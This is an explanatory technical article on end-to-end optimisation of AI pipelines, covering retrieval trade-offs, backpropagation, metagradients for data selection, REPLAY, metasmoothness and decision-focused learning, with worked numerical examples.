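# End-to-end optimisation of AI pipelines, from data selection to final output

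## What is end-to-end optimisation, and what is an upstream choice?

End-to-end optimisation means tuning the stages of an AI pipeline together to improve the score of the whole system. The older habit is to tune each stage for its own goal. A pipeline is a chain of stages in which the output of one stage is the input of the next. A stage can be a neural network, a fixed rule, a program that discards bad data, or a written instruction to a language model. An upstream choice is any decision made before the last stage, such as which data to keep, how to prepare an input, or what to pass on. The final metric, or downstream objective, is the score the builders use to judge the whole pipeline.

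Suppose a company wants a system that answers factual questions. It downloads a large part of the web and runs a filter to remove pages that resemble spam or gibberish. A tokeniser, a program that cuts text into words and pieces of words, turns the remaining pages into sequences of numbered units. A language model trains on those sequences by learning to predict the next unit. When a user asks a question, a retriever searches a document collection and places the best matches next to the question, and the language model reads both and writes an answer. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the model in that role is called the reader. The company then tests the system, and the final metric is the share of questions it answers correctly. The filter, tokeniser and retriever are all upstream of the answer, even though the first two finish long before the first question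 arrives and the retriever runs just before the answer is written.

The test questions have to be held-out data, which are examples the company keeps out of training. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) considered performance on the training set to be of little practical interest, because what matters is the error rate in the field, which can be estimated only from examples not used in training. If the company tries forty filters and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck on those particular questions. The company then needs a second held-out set, one that played no part in the search, to get an unbiased estimate.

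### Stage-wise and joint training

In stage-wise training, the company tunes each stage for its own goal and then connects the stages. It might train the retriever on pairs of questions and matching documents, and judge the filter by how well it agrees with human ratings of page quality. LeCun and colleagues wrote that engineers of their day typically tuned each module "outside of its context", assembled the system and then adjusted a few parameters by hand. *DiffML* (Hilprecht, Hammacher and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar habit in ordinary data science, where practitioners typically fix the preprocessing steps and train only the model at the end.

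*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several good practical reasons for working this way: a cloud provider may own one of the models and allow no changes to it, two models may run in incompatible software, one may need retraining every few hours and another only rarely, and a single upstream model may feed hundreds or thousands of others whose needs conflict.

Joint training tunes several stages together on the final metric. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, write the goal for a whole system Φ as

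maximise (1/N) Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

where qᵢ is one of N training questions, mᵢ is whatever the scorer needs to judge the answer (the correct answer, for instance) and μ is the metric. The formula contains no term for the quality of any single stage. A retriever that finds the right document earns nothing for it unless the answer improves.

The remaining problem is to turn one score at the end into corrections for every stage. The standard tool is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number in the system. Each slope measures how fast the error would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently, starting at the output and working back stage by stage. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. The input is 2, a is 3 and b is 0.5, so the first stage passes on 6 and the pipeline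 outputs 3, but the right answer was 4. If the quantity to reduce is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is 3 − 4 = −1. The slope for b is that −1 times the 6 that entered the second stage, or −6. The slope for a is −1 times b, which is −0.5, times the original input of 2, or −1. Both slopes are negative, so a small increase in either number reduces the error. This gives a correction for the first stage even though nobody specified what that stage should have output.

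The same arithmetic works for millions of numbers on the condition, stated by LeCun and colleagues, that each stage responds smoothly, almost everywhere, to small changes in its parameters and inputs. A count of correct answers fails this condition because an answer switches from wrong to right with no gradual change in between. Engineers therefore train on a loss, a smooth substitute for the metric, such as how improbable the model rated the correct answer.

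### Three kinds of upstream choice

Upstream choices differ in what lies between the choice and the score.

Differentiable modules, such as a language model or a neural retriever, are the easiest to optimise end to end. A neural retriever converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and compares them. Backpropagation can compute gradients for the weights of these modules directly, as long as every later step is also differentiable. Keeping only the top five documents is not a differentiable step, so it stops gradients from flowing back from the answer to the retriever.

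Choices about training data affect the final output through a whole training run. The web-page filter changes which pages the model learns from, which changes the model's weights and therefore its answers to test questions. Training one model per filter is the simplest form of bilevel optimisation, an outer search in which an inner training run produces the model used to score each choice. Hilprecht and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ten independent yes-or-no decisions would require 1,024 training runs. An alternative that takes less computation is to use a metagradient, the derivative of the final metric taken back through the training run. *DiffML* describes a small version of this idea. The procedure gives each source of data a weight that scales its influence on the model's updates. After an update, it uses a second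 batch of examples, ideally from a small clean held-out set, to check whether the update helped, and it lowers the weight of a source whose examples made the results worse.

The remaining kind consists of discrete rules and text, such as the tokeniser's vocabulary, the number of documents to return, the choice of which model to call and the wording of a prompt. No prompt lies a hundredth of the way from "answer briefly" to "cite a source", so there is no slope to follow. Lee and colleagues divide each component's parameters into numerical ones, such as weights, and textual ones, such as prompts. *Optimas* (2025) adds that real systems mix prompts, hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training), model selections and weights, and that this mixture makes them harder to tune jointly. The tokeniser is difficult to optimise both because its rules are discrete and because changing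 them normally means retraining the language model.

### How a better stage can make a worse system

Suppose the retriever finds the right document for 80% of questions, and the reader answers correctly in 90% of those cases. The system's overall score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. An engineer then sets the retriever to return more documents. It finds the right one 85% of the time, but the extra text distracts the reader, whose accuracy falls to 82%. The overall score drops to 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 0.70, even though the retriever has improved by five points. An engineer who measured only the retriever would keep the change. To break even, the reader's accuracy would have had to stay at about 84.7%.

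The product assumes that the reader always fails without the right document, which is too strict. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied questions whose answers require several documents, with a tight limit on the text given to the reader. Even when the retriever found every necessary document, the answer was missing from the trimmed text in 27% of cases, though in a few of these the text paraphrased it. Readers gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when it was present and 11% of the time when it was not. If the imaginary reader also succeeds 11% of the time without the right document, the two scores rise to about 0.74 and 0.71. Their order does not change, and no higher figure would reverse it, because a reader that can answer without the document gains less from better retrieval.

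Real systems behave in a similar way. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave four language models increasing numbers of passages. Recall, the usual measure of how often a retriever finds relevant material, kept rising. With the stronger of two retrievers, answer accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply or levelled off, while with the weaker one it mostly kept rising. Jin and colleagues blame "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer, and found that those from a good retriever mislead a language model more than those from a poor one.

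*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) isolates the effect by always including the right passage, so retrieval never misses it. Adding 19 misleading passages cut exact-match accuracy from 52.5% to 24.5% in one small reader and from 51.5% to 22.0% in another. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar passages raised the first reader's accuracy only to 30.5%, so similarity explains part of the drop and the amount of text may explain much of the rest.

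The best number of documents therefore depends on more than one stage. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), readers did best with one or two documents from a strong retriever, but with a weaker keyword-based retriever they were still improving at five. The effect of retrieved text also depends on the reader. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared answers to medical questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Adding the passages lowered GPT-4o's score slightly, from 71.1% to 70.5%, and Llama-3.1's by more, from 49.4% to 45.8%. All of these readers are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results show that the effect exists but are a poor guide to its size in a current system.

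The problem also occurs outside text. Wu and colleagues coined the term "self-defeating improvement" for a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. Their example is a driving system in which one network estimates depth from a pair of cameras and others use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth network reduced its error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The depth score counted errors that mattered little for finding cars. The detector probably got worse because the new depth network had improved on nearby objects at the expense of distant ones, and most cars in the data are fairly far away.

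For pedestrians, the precision of the same type of detector dropped further, from 34.42 to 27.64, and for a different reason. The evaluation covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant ones, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the new depth network raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. So a drop in the final metric after an upstream change does not prove that the upstream stage got worse for its purpose, because the later stage may have failed to use the improvement.

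### The cheque reader of 1998

The idea of training a whole chain on its final result is older than the current systems. The best-known early case is the bank-cheque reader that LeCun and colleagues built at AT&T. It located the fields on a cheque that might hold the amount, cut them into pieces of ink, scored each piece as a possible character, discarded strings that could not be a valid amount and chose the best of the remaining readings. The steps passed forward a graph of alternatives, each with a numerical penalty, rather than committing to one answer at a time as they ordinarily would. Because the penalties came from smooth functions, training could use an error in the final amount to correct earlier steps. Banks in the United States began using the system in June 1996, and by the time of their paper on it, LeCun and colleagues reported that it was reading millions of cheques a day.

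An earlier conference paper by Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio, *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks*, describes the method as computing gradients of one global objective for all the parameters. In practice, the builders set the parameters of the first two stages by hand and trained the character recogniser on 500,000 labelled images, then on characters cut from real cheques. They then tuned the assembled system on whole cheques, but in the version they tested, this step covered a small subset of the parameters. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly with 1% errors and passed the rest to human operators. Its predecessor read 68% correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement to a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar of amounts, and a design that was easy to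 adjust, and they call the contribution of global training "only minor".

Better evidence for joint training comes from another system in the same paper, which reads handwriting entered on a pen computer. Its recogniser was first trained on single characters, then trained further on whole words, jointly with the later stages. Without a dictionary, this joint training reduced word errors from 38% to 26%. With a dictionary of 25,461 words, which already removed most errors, it reduced them from 4.6% to 3.2%, a difference of about a dozen words in a test of 881.

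### Three claims in one phrase

"Trained end to end" can mean that all of a system's stages are learned, that they are learned together, or that they are learned from the final metric alone. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The depth network and the detectors in the driving example are all learned, but engineers trained them separately. Stages can also learn together without relying on the final metric alone. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole. Glasmachers notes that it can include auxiliary objectives, which are extra goals that may affect only parts of the network and usually serve to avoid slow learning or poor solutions. A company that picks one of two fixed web-page filters by test score uses the final metric to make an upstream choice but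 doesn't train the filter.

The cheque reader meets none of the three criteria if they are applied strictly. It used hand-written rules to find the places to cut, global training covered only some of the parameters, and the recogniser got most of its skill from training on labelled characters.

The distinction affects which conclusions the evidence supports. An improvement from replacing a hand-written rule with a network supports learning that stage, but does not settle whether the stage should be trained jointly with the others. A system that performs better with joint training than with separate training may still have depended on labels for its intermediate steps. Only the claim about training on the final metric alone amounts to pure outcome supervision, in which the quality of the end result is the only training signal. Process supervision instead scores each step without reference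 to that result.

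## How can the final metric change an early stage?

If every later stage is differentiable, backpropagation can carry the final score all the way back to an early one. Write a for a parameter of the first stage, h for what that stage passes on, y for the pipeline's output and L for the loss. Then

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂a

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the time this route takes at a small constant multiple of running the function itself, though the software must also keep the intermediate results of the forward run in memory. The route gives exact slopes for the loss, but if the loss is a poor stand-in for the metric, following those slopes will adjust every stage towards the wrong goal.

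Building a good stand-in can take some ingenuity. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, wanted a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, to put chatbots in the same order as human voters did. A chatbot's rank is a count, one plus the number of rivals with a higher score, so they replaced each comparison with a logistic curve σ, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1:

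soft rank of i = 1 + Σ σ((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ), summed over the rivals j

Here u is a chatbot's average score and τ is a temperature that sets how gradual the curve is. If two chatbots score 1.0 and 0.9 and τ is 0.1, their soft ranks are 1.27 and 1.73 instead of 1 and 2. A smaller τ brings the soft ranks closer to the true ranks, but it also flattens the curve for most pairs, which removes the slopes that training needs.

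### Turning a choice into a weight

Backpropagation stops at a discrete choice, such as which of two methods should fill the gaps in a table. A relaxation replaces the choice with a blend. Hilprecht and colleagues give each alternative i an adjustable number λᵢ, convert these numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and feed the weighted sum to the model:

σᵢ = exp(λᵢ) / Σ exp(λⱼ), x̃ = Σ σᵢxᵢ

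The weights σᵢ are the softmax of the parameters λᵢ. Suppose one method would fill a gap with 10 and another with 14, and both start with a weight of 0.5, so the model receives the weighted average, x̃ = 12. The gradient of the loss L with respect to λᵢ is ∂L/∂x̃ × σᵢ(xᵢ − x̃), where xᵢ is the value from method i. If a larger value would have reduced the loss, training raises the λ of the method that gave 14 and lowers the λ of the other.

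A pipeline that blends the alternatives with learned weights has to run all of them on every example, but engineers train it once instead of once per combination. Hilprecht and colleagues tested this on three tables, one with missing values, one with outliers and one with typing errors. The learned blend was competitive with the best fixed cleaning method on each table, and it beat all of them on the table with outliers. Blending introduces a bias when the finished system has to choose a single alternative. For example, a crawler either keeps a web page or drops it, so rounding a weight of 0.6 up to 1 produces a different pipeline from the one the engineers trained.

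Gumbel-softmax is a variant that keeps the randomness of a real selection. If the options have probabilities πᵢ, the procedure adds to each log πᵢ a noise term gᵢ = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Picking the option with the largest total then selects each one with exactly its assigned probability. To get slopes, the procedure replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ:

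yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one option, as in a real choice, but the slopes vary widely from draw to draw. Raising the temperature makes the slopes steadier, but training then uses a blend of options again.

The straight-through estimator uses a hard choice on the forward run but calculates the slope on the backward run as if the choice were smooth. This option needs the least computation, since later stages process only what the pipeline selected, but the slope belongs to a different function from the one that ran. Suppose a gate passes a document to the reader when its score s is at least 0.5. Let m = 1 if the gate passes the document and m = 0 if it drops it, and let the loss be ½(m − 0.4)². Dropping the document gives a loss of 0.08 and passing it gives 0.18, so the gate should always drop it. The estimator treats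 m as if it rose one for one with s. Starting from s = 0.6 with a step size of 0.5, the score moves to 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. Instead of always dropping the document, the gate passes it in two rounds out of five, which matches the average of 0.4 that would be best if m could vary smoothly.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, apply a softmax relaxation to training data. Finding the best subset exactly is computationally intractable even for linear models, so they give each example in a batch a continuous weight, with the weights adding up to one. A separate network computes the weights from the text, so it can also rate pages it was not trained on. To build the final training set, they discard the lowest-rated examples and keep the rest, without weights.

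### Optimising through a training run

Choosing training data is a bilevel problem, with an inner training run inside an outer search:

minimise φ(θ(z)) over z, where θ(z) = A(z)

The vector z holds the upstream choices, such as one weight per example. The whole training procedure, A, returns the model θ(z), and φ is that model's loss on held-out data. In practice, training usually stops when the computational budget runs out, well before the model reaches the best possible fit. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) therefore defines the result of training as the model that a fixed amount of computation C produces from the chosen data.

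A model with a single parameter θ is enough to work through the whole procedure. It starts at 0 and has two training examples, with targets 1 and −1. The loss on each is half the squared error, their weights w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5, and the step size is 1. The held-out target is 1, so the example with target 1 is helpful and the other is harmful, though nothing in the training set marks them that way. One training step gives

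θ = 0 − [w₁(0 − 1) + w₂(0 + 1)] = w₁ − w₂ = 0

The examples cancel out, the model stays at 0, and the held-out loss is ½(0 − 1)² = 0.5.

The slope of the held-out loss with respect to θ is 0 − 1 = −1. A small increase in w₁ raises θ by the same amount, and one in w₂ lowers it equally. The metagradient is therefore −1 × 1 = −1 for the helpful example and −1 × −1 = +1 for the harmful one. An outer step of size 0.25 moves each weight against its metagradient, to 0.75 and 0.25. Retraining from 0 gives θ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the held-out loss falls to ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. At the new weights the metagradient is −0.5 for the helpful example and +0.5 for the harmful one. Another outer step gives weights of 0.875 and 0.125, θ = 0.75 and a loss of about 0.03.

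Each of these improvements required a full retraining. They also depended entirely on the held-out target. If the target had been −1, the same arithmetic would have suppressed the other example.

For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient is minus the step size times the dot product of the held-out gradient and the example's gradient. The outer step therefore raises the weight of examples that push the model in the same direction as the held-out data. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, point out that this formula no longer holds under Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update using running averages of past gradients. They used metagradients to train a generator of synthetic text. When they computed the metagradients through plain gradient descent, the text did not have the intended effect on the model trained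 on it. Metagradients computed through Adam worked, even with only one training step.

One weight per example is still not a filter, because it gives no rating for a page that arrives tomorrow. Driss and colleagues make the weight a function of the example's content, wᵢ = h(zᵢ; ψ), and use the chain rule once more:

slope for ψ = Σ (metagradient for wᵢ) × ∂h(zᵢ; ψ)/∂ψ

The paper's weighting rule takes a fixed numerical summary of each example as input and has 4,609 parameters regardless of dataset size. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as using a separate weight for each of about 45,000 examples.

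### Three ways to compute the metagradient

Real training takes thousands of steps. Write sₜ for the state of training after t steps, which includes the model's weights and the optimiser's running averages, and hₜ for the update that produces the next state, so that sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). Unrolling treats this sequence as one long pipeline and backpropagates through it:

metagradient = Σ (∂φ/∂sₜ) × (∂hₜ₋₁/∂z), summed over t = 1 … T

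The calculation starts with the final state and works backwards, adding up z's effect at each step. Standard software applied directly to the whole run would have to store the result of every elementary operation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits. Differentiating one step at a time uses less memory, but it still needs every state of the run in reverse order.

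Truncated unrolling saves memory by going back through only the last few steps. Implicit differentiation ignores the path altogether and asks how the end point would move. It assumes that training reached a minimum of the training loss ℒ, where the gradient is zero. If z changes slightly, the weights must shift just enough to keep the gradient at zero. *NoiseRater* derives the size of that shift for a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. *NoiseRater* (2026) and earlier work arrive at

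metagradient = −(∂φ/∂θ) × H⁻¹ × (∂²ℒ/∂θ∂z)

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves.

The one-parameter model shows how the methods differ if it takes ten steps of size 0.5 instead of one step of size 1. With equal weights it stays at 0, but a small change to w₁ moves the minimum, and each step then covers half the remaining distance to it. The true metagradient for w₁ is −(1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about −0.999. Truncating to the last two steps gives −(1 − 0.5²) = −0.75. The implicit formula gives −1, which is almost right because ten steps nearly reach the new minimum. If training stops after one step, the true value is −0.5, but the implicit formula still gives −1.

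Wan and colleagues object that a limited budget usually stops training before the gradient reaches zero, so the formula describes a different model from the one training produced. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so practical methods approximate its inverse. Engstrom and colleagues add that the method loses its guarantee of correctness on neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped, and that it can adjust only settings that appear in the loss. It can tune weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not the learning rate, which changes the path training takes but not the location of the minimum.

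The evidence on truncation is mixed. Calian and colleagues tried going back through one, two, four and eight updates and settled on two, which worked about as well as more. Driss and colleagues cut the training run into segments, differentiated through one segment at a time and updated the data weights after each. Using 10 or 20 segments reduced the resources needed in proportion, but segments of only a few steps did significant harm. Thrush and colleagues tried to make a model's weights form a small picture of the number 67 by training it on synthetic text. Comparing metagradients through 1, 8 and 96 steps, they found a weak tendency for more steps to work better. The only perfect picture came from a 96-step version, on a second attempt.

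The studies had different goals, which may explain part of the disagreement. Calian and colleagues used held-out data from the same source as the training data, while Driss and colleagues often targeted a specialised subject. A short window favours data that help immediately, but this bias probably matters less when the target resembles the training set.

### REPLAY: recomputing the run instead of storing it

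Engstrom and colleagues designed REPLAY to compute the metagradient of the full run without storing every training state. They make training deterministic by fixing the order of the data and every other source of randomness. REPLAY can then recover any past state by restarting from an earlier one and training forward again. It divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment into k parts in the same way, and repeats this until it holds k consecutive states in memory. It backpropagates through those, deletes them and rebuilds the states before them.

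For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores on the order of k × logₖ(T) states and runs training 1 + logₖ(T) times in total. In a run with 1,024 states and a billion-parameter model trained with Adam, each state holds about three billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at standard precision, so storing them all would take about 12 terabytes. With k = 2, REPLAY needs to store only about 20 states (240 gigabytes) but takes the equivalent of 11 training runs. With k = 32, it stores about 64 states (770 gigabytes) and takes only three runs.

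Those counts leave out the differentiation itself. REPLAY has to differentiate through the backward pass in every training step, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The 2025 implementation also needed higher numerical precision than large training runs normally use, and it could not use the specialised software that speeds them up. The largest model in those experiments had two billion parameters, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Driss and colleagues avoid some of the computation by learning data weights with a half-billion-parameter model and then reusing them to train models of up to seven billion parameters.

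Even an exact metagradient may measure the effect of a slightly different change from the one researchers want to make. Engstrom and colleagues select data by choosing how many times each example appears in the training set. These counts are whole numbers, so the metric has no derivative with respect to them. Instead, they add an infinitesimal extra weight for every example at one chosen training step and compute the metagradient with respect to that weight. In their experiment with an image-and-text model, they chose step 2,800 of 3,125, so the derivative had to pass through only about the last 325 steps. They then use the sign of the result to add or remove one copy of each example in a random portion of the data. They are therefore using the effect of a tiny amount of extra data late in training to estimate the effect of another copy throughout training.

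### When the exact slope is useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training procedures, many of the metagradients were plus or minus infinity, and metagradients generally did not help to improve the setup. The infinities arise because an early choice affects the final model through every later step, and each step multiplies its effect by some factor. A factor of 1.1 over 1,000 steps gives about 10⁴¹, which is beyond the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. A factor of 0.9 gives a number so small that the computer rounds it to zero. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) proves an upper limit on how quickly the outer slope can change, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of inner steps. The infinities show that such growth happens in practice, which an upper limit alone cannot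 establish.

Even a finite slope may be of little use if tiny changes to the training data send the run down different paths. The held-out loss then becomes a jagged surface, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. A function is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β for each unit of distance moved. Moving against the slope with a step size of 1/β is then certain to reduce the function, unless the slope is already zero. When β is large, this guarantee covers only tiny steps.

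Engstrom and colleagues adapt this idea to training under the name metasmoothness. Write f(z) for the final score after training with setup z, and choose a direction v and a small distance h. They estimate the slope at two neighbouring points and measure how much it changed:

Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h
S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h

Calculating S takes three training runs and no metagradients, so a numerical fault in REPLAY cannot affect it. A low S means the procedure is smooth. In the one-parameter example, S is 1 along w₁ for every h.

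A value of 200 would be hard to interpret, so they also define a score between −1 and 1, where higher is smoother, based on the trained weights instead of the loss. They train with setups z, z + hv and z + 2hv and check whether each weight moves in the same direction at both steps. Suppose one weight goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6 across the three runs and another goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.2. The first counts as +1 because it kept going, and the second as −1 because it turned back. Each counts in proportion to its overall change, so the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

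They used this score to compare ways of training a small image classifier, with z standing for changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard recipes scored poorly. Several modifications helped:

- making the network wider;
- placing batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network, before the nonlinear functions instead of after them;
- shrinking the network's final output, by a factor of ten in one experiment.

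In other experiments they replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. For models trained with Adam, they added a small constant under the square root in the update rule, which stops the derivative from becoming extremely large when the value under the root is close to zero. They also took smoothness into account when choosing the learning rate for these models.

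The smoothest recipes were still nearly as accurate as the best ones, and the score strongly predicted how much metagradients could change the held-out loss. However, the score was computed from one random direction at one point, and the detailed comparison covered only one small network. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a related result, that predictions of how training data affect a model are valid under some training recipes but not others.

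An engineer who has to keep an ordinary training recipe can compute metagradients on a smooth version of it and apply the result to the original. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by altering 2.5% of a classifier's training images to reduce its accuracy. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 78% under the smooth recipe they had optimised against, and most of the effect carried over to a standard recipe, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

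### Learning from scores alone

If a stage has no gradient, as with a prompt, engineers can try different choices and learn from the scores. They can also use written feedback to revise prompts.

A policy gradient makes the choice random and adjusts the probabilities. Wan and colleagues include each training example i with probability sᵢ. If m is the resulting selection and L(m) is the held-out loss of the model trained on it, then

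slope of the average loss = average of L(m) × ∂ log p(m | s)/∂s

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the training run or the metric, so the metric can be a plain count of correct answers. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy, and each outer step requires K complete training runs, one for each sampled selection. Wan and colleagues consider even K = 5 prohibitive.

Wan and colleagues replace the full training runs of conventional bilevel methods with a penalty, and report a speed-up of 3 to 20 times. Their method trains one model on the held-out loss and penalises it when its loss on the selected data departs from the loss expected for a selection of that size. A curve fitted to a few earlier runs gives the expected loss. Because the curve depends only on the number of examples, it misses any difference in how quickly a model can learn from two selections of equal size.

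A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's score from the examples in its training set. To fit one, engineers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's score. In a linear datamodel, each example has one coefficient, which estimates its effect on the score. Almost all the compute goes into the training runs. The linear form introduces bias because it assumes that the effects of individual examples add up.

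The one-parameter model has only four possible training sets, so all these methods can be compared in full. Included examples have a weight of 0.5 and excluded ones 0, and the policy gradient starts with both probabilities at 0.5.

| Examples included | Held-out loss | Policy-gradient estimate for the helpful example, from this draw alone | Loss predicted by the datamodel | Loss predicted by the metagradient |
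|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Helpful only | 0.125 | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Harmful only | 1.125 | −2.25 | 1.0625 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |

The four policy-gradient estimates average −0.5, which is correct because including the helpful example more often lowers the loss. But two of the four have the wrong sign, including the one from the best possible training set. The standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a typical loss from L(m) before multiplying.

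The datamodel, fitted to all four runs, gives the helpful example a coefficient of −0.5 and the harmful one +0.5. The metagradient predicts effects of the same size from a single run, by multiplying the slopes at the full dataset, −1 and +1, by the change in weight, 0.5. Because the slopes do not depend on which examples are removed, one calculation yields a prediction for every subset, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced the method and reports nearly exact predictions for real networks. Those predictions apply to one run with a fixed starting point and order of data. Conventional attribution instead estimates the average effect over fresh random starts, as *MathaMAGICal* explains. An engineer who plans to retrain with a different random seed needs that average.

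Thrush and colleagues combine metagradients with a policy gradient to train a text generator. The generator writes word by word, so gradients can't pass through its output. Training a model on each complete dataset to score the generator would give only one reward per training run. Instead, they train the model once on a batch of generated texts and use each text's metagradient as its reward. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, this approximates the true policy gradient, with an error that shrinks as the training steps get smaller and the batches get larger. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but their experiments worked only with Adam.

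If there are only a few numbers to choose, Bayesian optimisation can make each training run count for more. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *DUET*, consider a company that cannot read its users' encrypted conversations and receives only a rating of how well its model did. The company wants to know what proportions of its training data should come from encyclopaedias, news, medicine and so on. From the mixtures tried so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the loss of any untried mixture r, as a mean μ(r) and an uncertainty σ(r), on the assumption that similar mixtures perform similarly. The next mixture to try is the one with the lowest value of

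μ(r) − βσ(r)

where β sets how much the search favours the unknown. With β = 1, a mixture with a predicted loss of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.10 scores 0.45, and the search tries it before a safer one at 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02, which scores 0.48.

Chen and colleagues judge such a search by its cumulative regret, the sum over all rounds of the gap between the loss obtained and the best possible loss. Every round still requires training at least one new model. To keep the search small, they use the ratings only to set the proportion of data from each source. Within each source, they pick individual examples using a separate estimate of quality, which they calculate in advance from a model trained on that source alone. The users' ratings therefore determine how much medical text the model trains on, but don't directly affect which medical pages are chosen.

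## When does joint training beat training each stage separately?

Using the final metric to train an early stage is worth the trouble only if it produces a better system than tuning that stage alone. Researchers have compared the two approaches most closely in a two-stage pipeline, where a model predicts unknown quantities and an optimiser uses the predictions to search for the best permitted decision. A delivery company, for example, might predict travel times and then compute the quickest route. The second stage is a known calculation, so the approaches differ only in how engineers train the first.

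The stage-wise version has the name predict-then-optimise. Engineers train the model to predict accurately, usually by minimising the squared error, and the optimiser then treats the predictions as true. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, contrast this with the method in their title, which trains the model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. The usual measure of that quality is decision regret:

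regret = f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

Here c is the vector of true values, ĉ is the vector of predicted values, x*(·) is the decision the optimiser makes from the values it is given, and f(x, c) is the cost of decision x when the true values are c. Regret is the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth. The model does not affect the second term, so minimising regret is the same as minimising the real cost of the decisions.

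A perfect prediction has zero regret, but the more accurate of two imperfect predictions can lead to a worse decision. Mandi and colleagues give the example of choosing one of two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predictions of 0 and 6 are far off but still lead to choosing the better item. Predictions of 2.8 and 2.7 are each off by only 0.3, yet they lead to choosing the wrong item, with a regret of 0.5.

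*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on when ordinary prediction models fail, shows how training a model for accuracy can lead to wrong decisions. In its example, a driver chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions x, such as the weather. The second route's cost follows a curve, but the model can only fit a straight line. The line with the smallest squared error fits most of the data well, but it has the driver switch routes at x = 4 instead of near x = 1, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever x is between those values. Another line fits far worse overall but switches at the right point. Minimising squared error selects the first line because it also counts errors at high values of x, where the choice of route is obvious anyway.

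### What the first stage hands over

A shop has to order stock before it knows the demand, which will be 0 or 100 units with equal chance. Each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 50, and an optimiser that takes this as certain orders 50 units. Half the time nobody buys anything and the leftovers cost 50. The other half, the shop is 50 units short, which costs 450. The average is 250. For any order w between 0 and 100, the average cost is

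½ × w + ½ × 9 × (100 − w) = 450 − 4w

which falls steadily to 50 at w = 100. With perfect foresight the shop would pay nothing, so these averages are also the average regrets, and no method can get below 50 without better information about demand.

A jointly trained predictor that can pass on only one number learns to output 100, because that leads to the cheapest order, even though the true average demand is 50.

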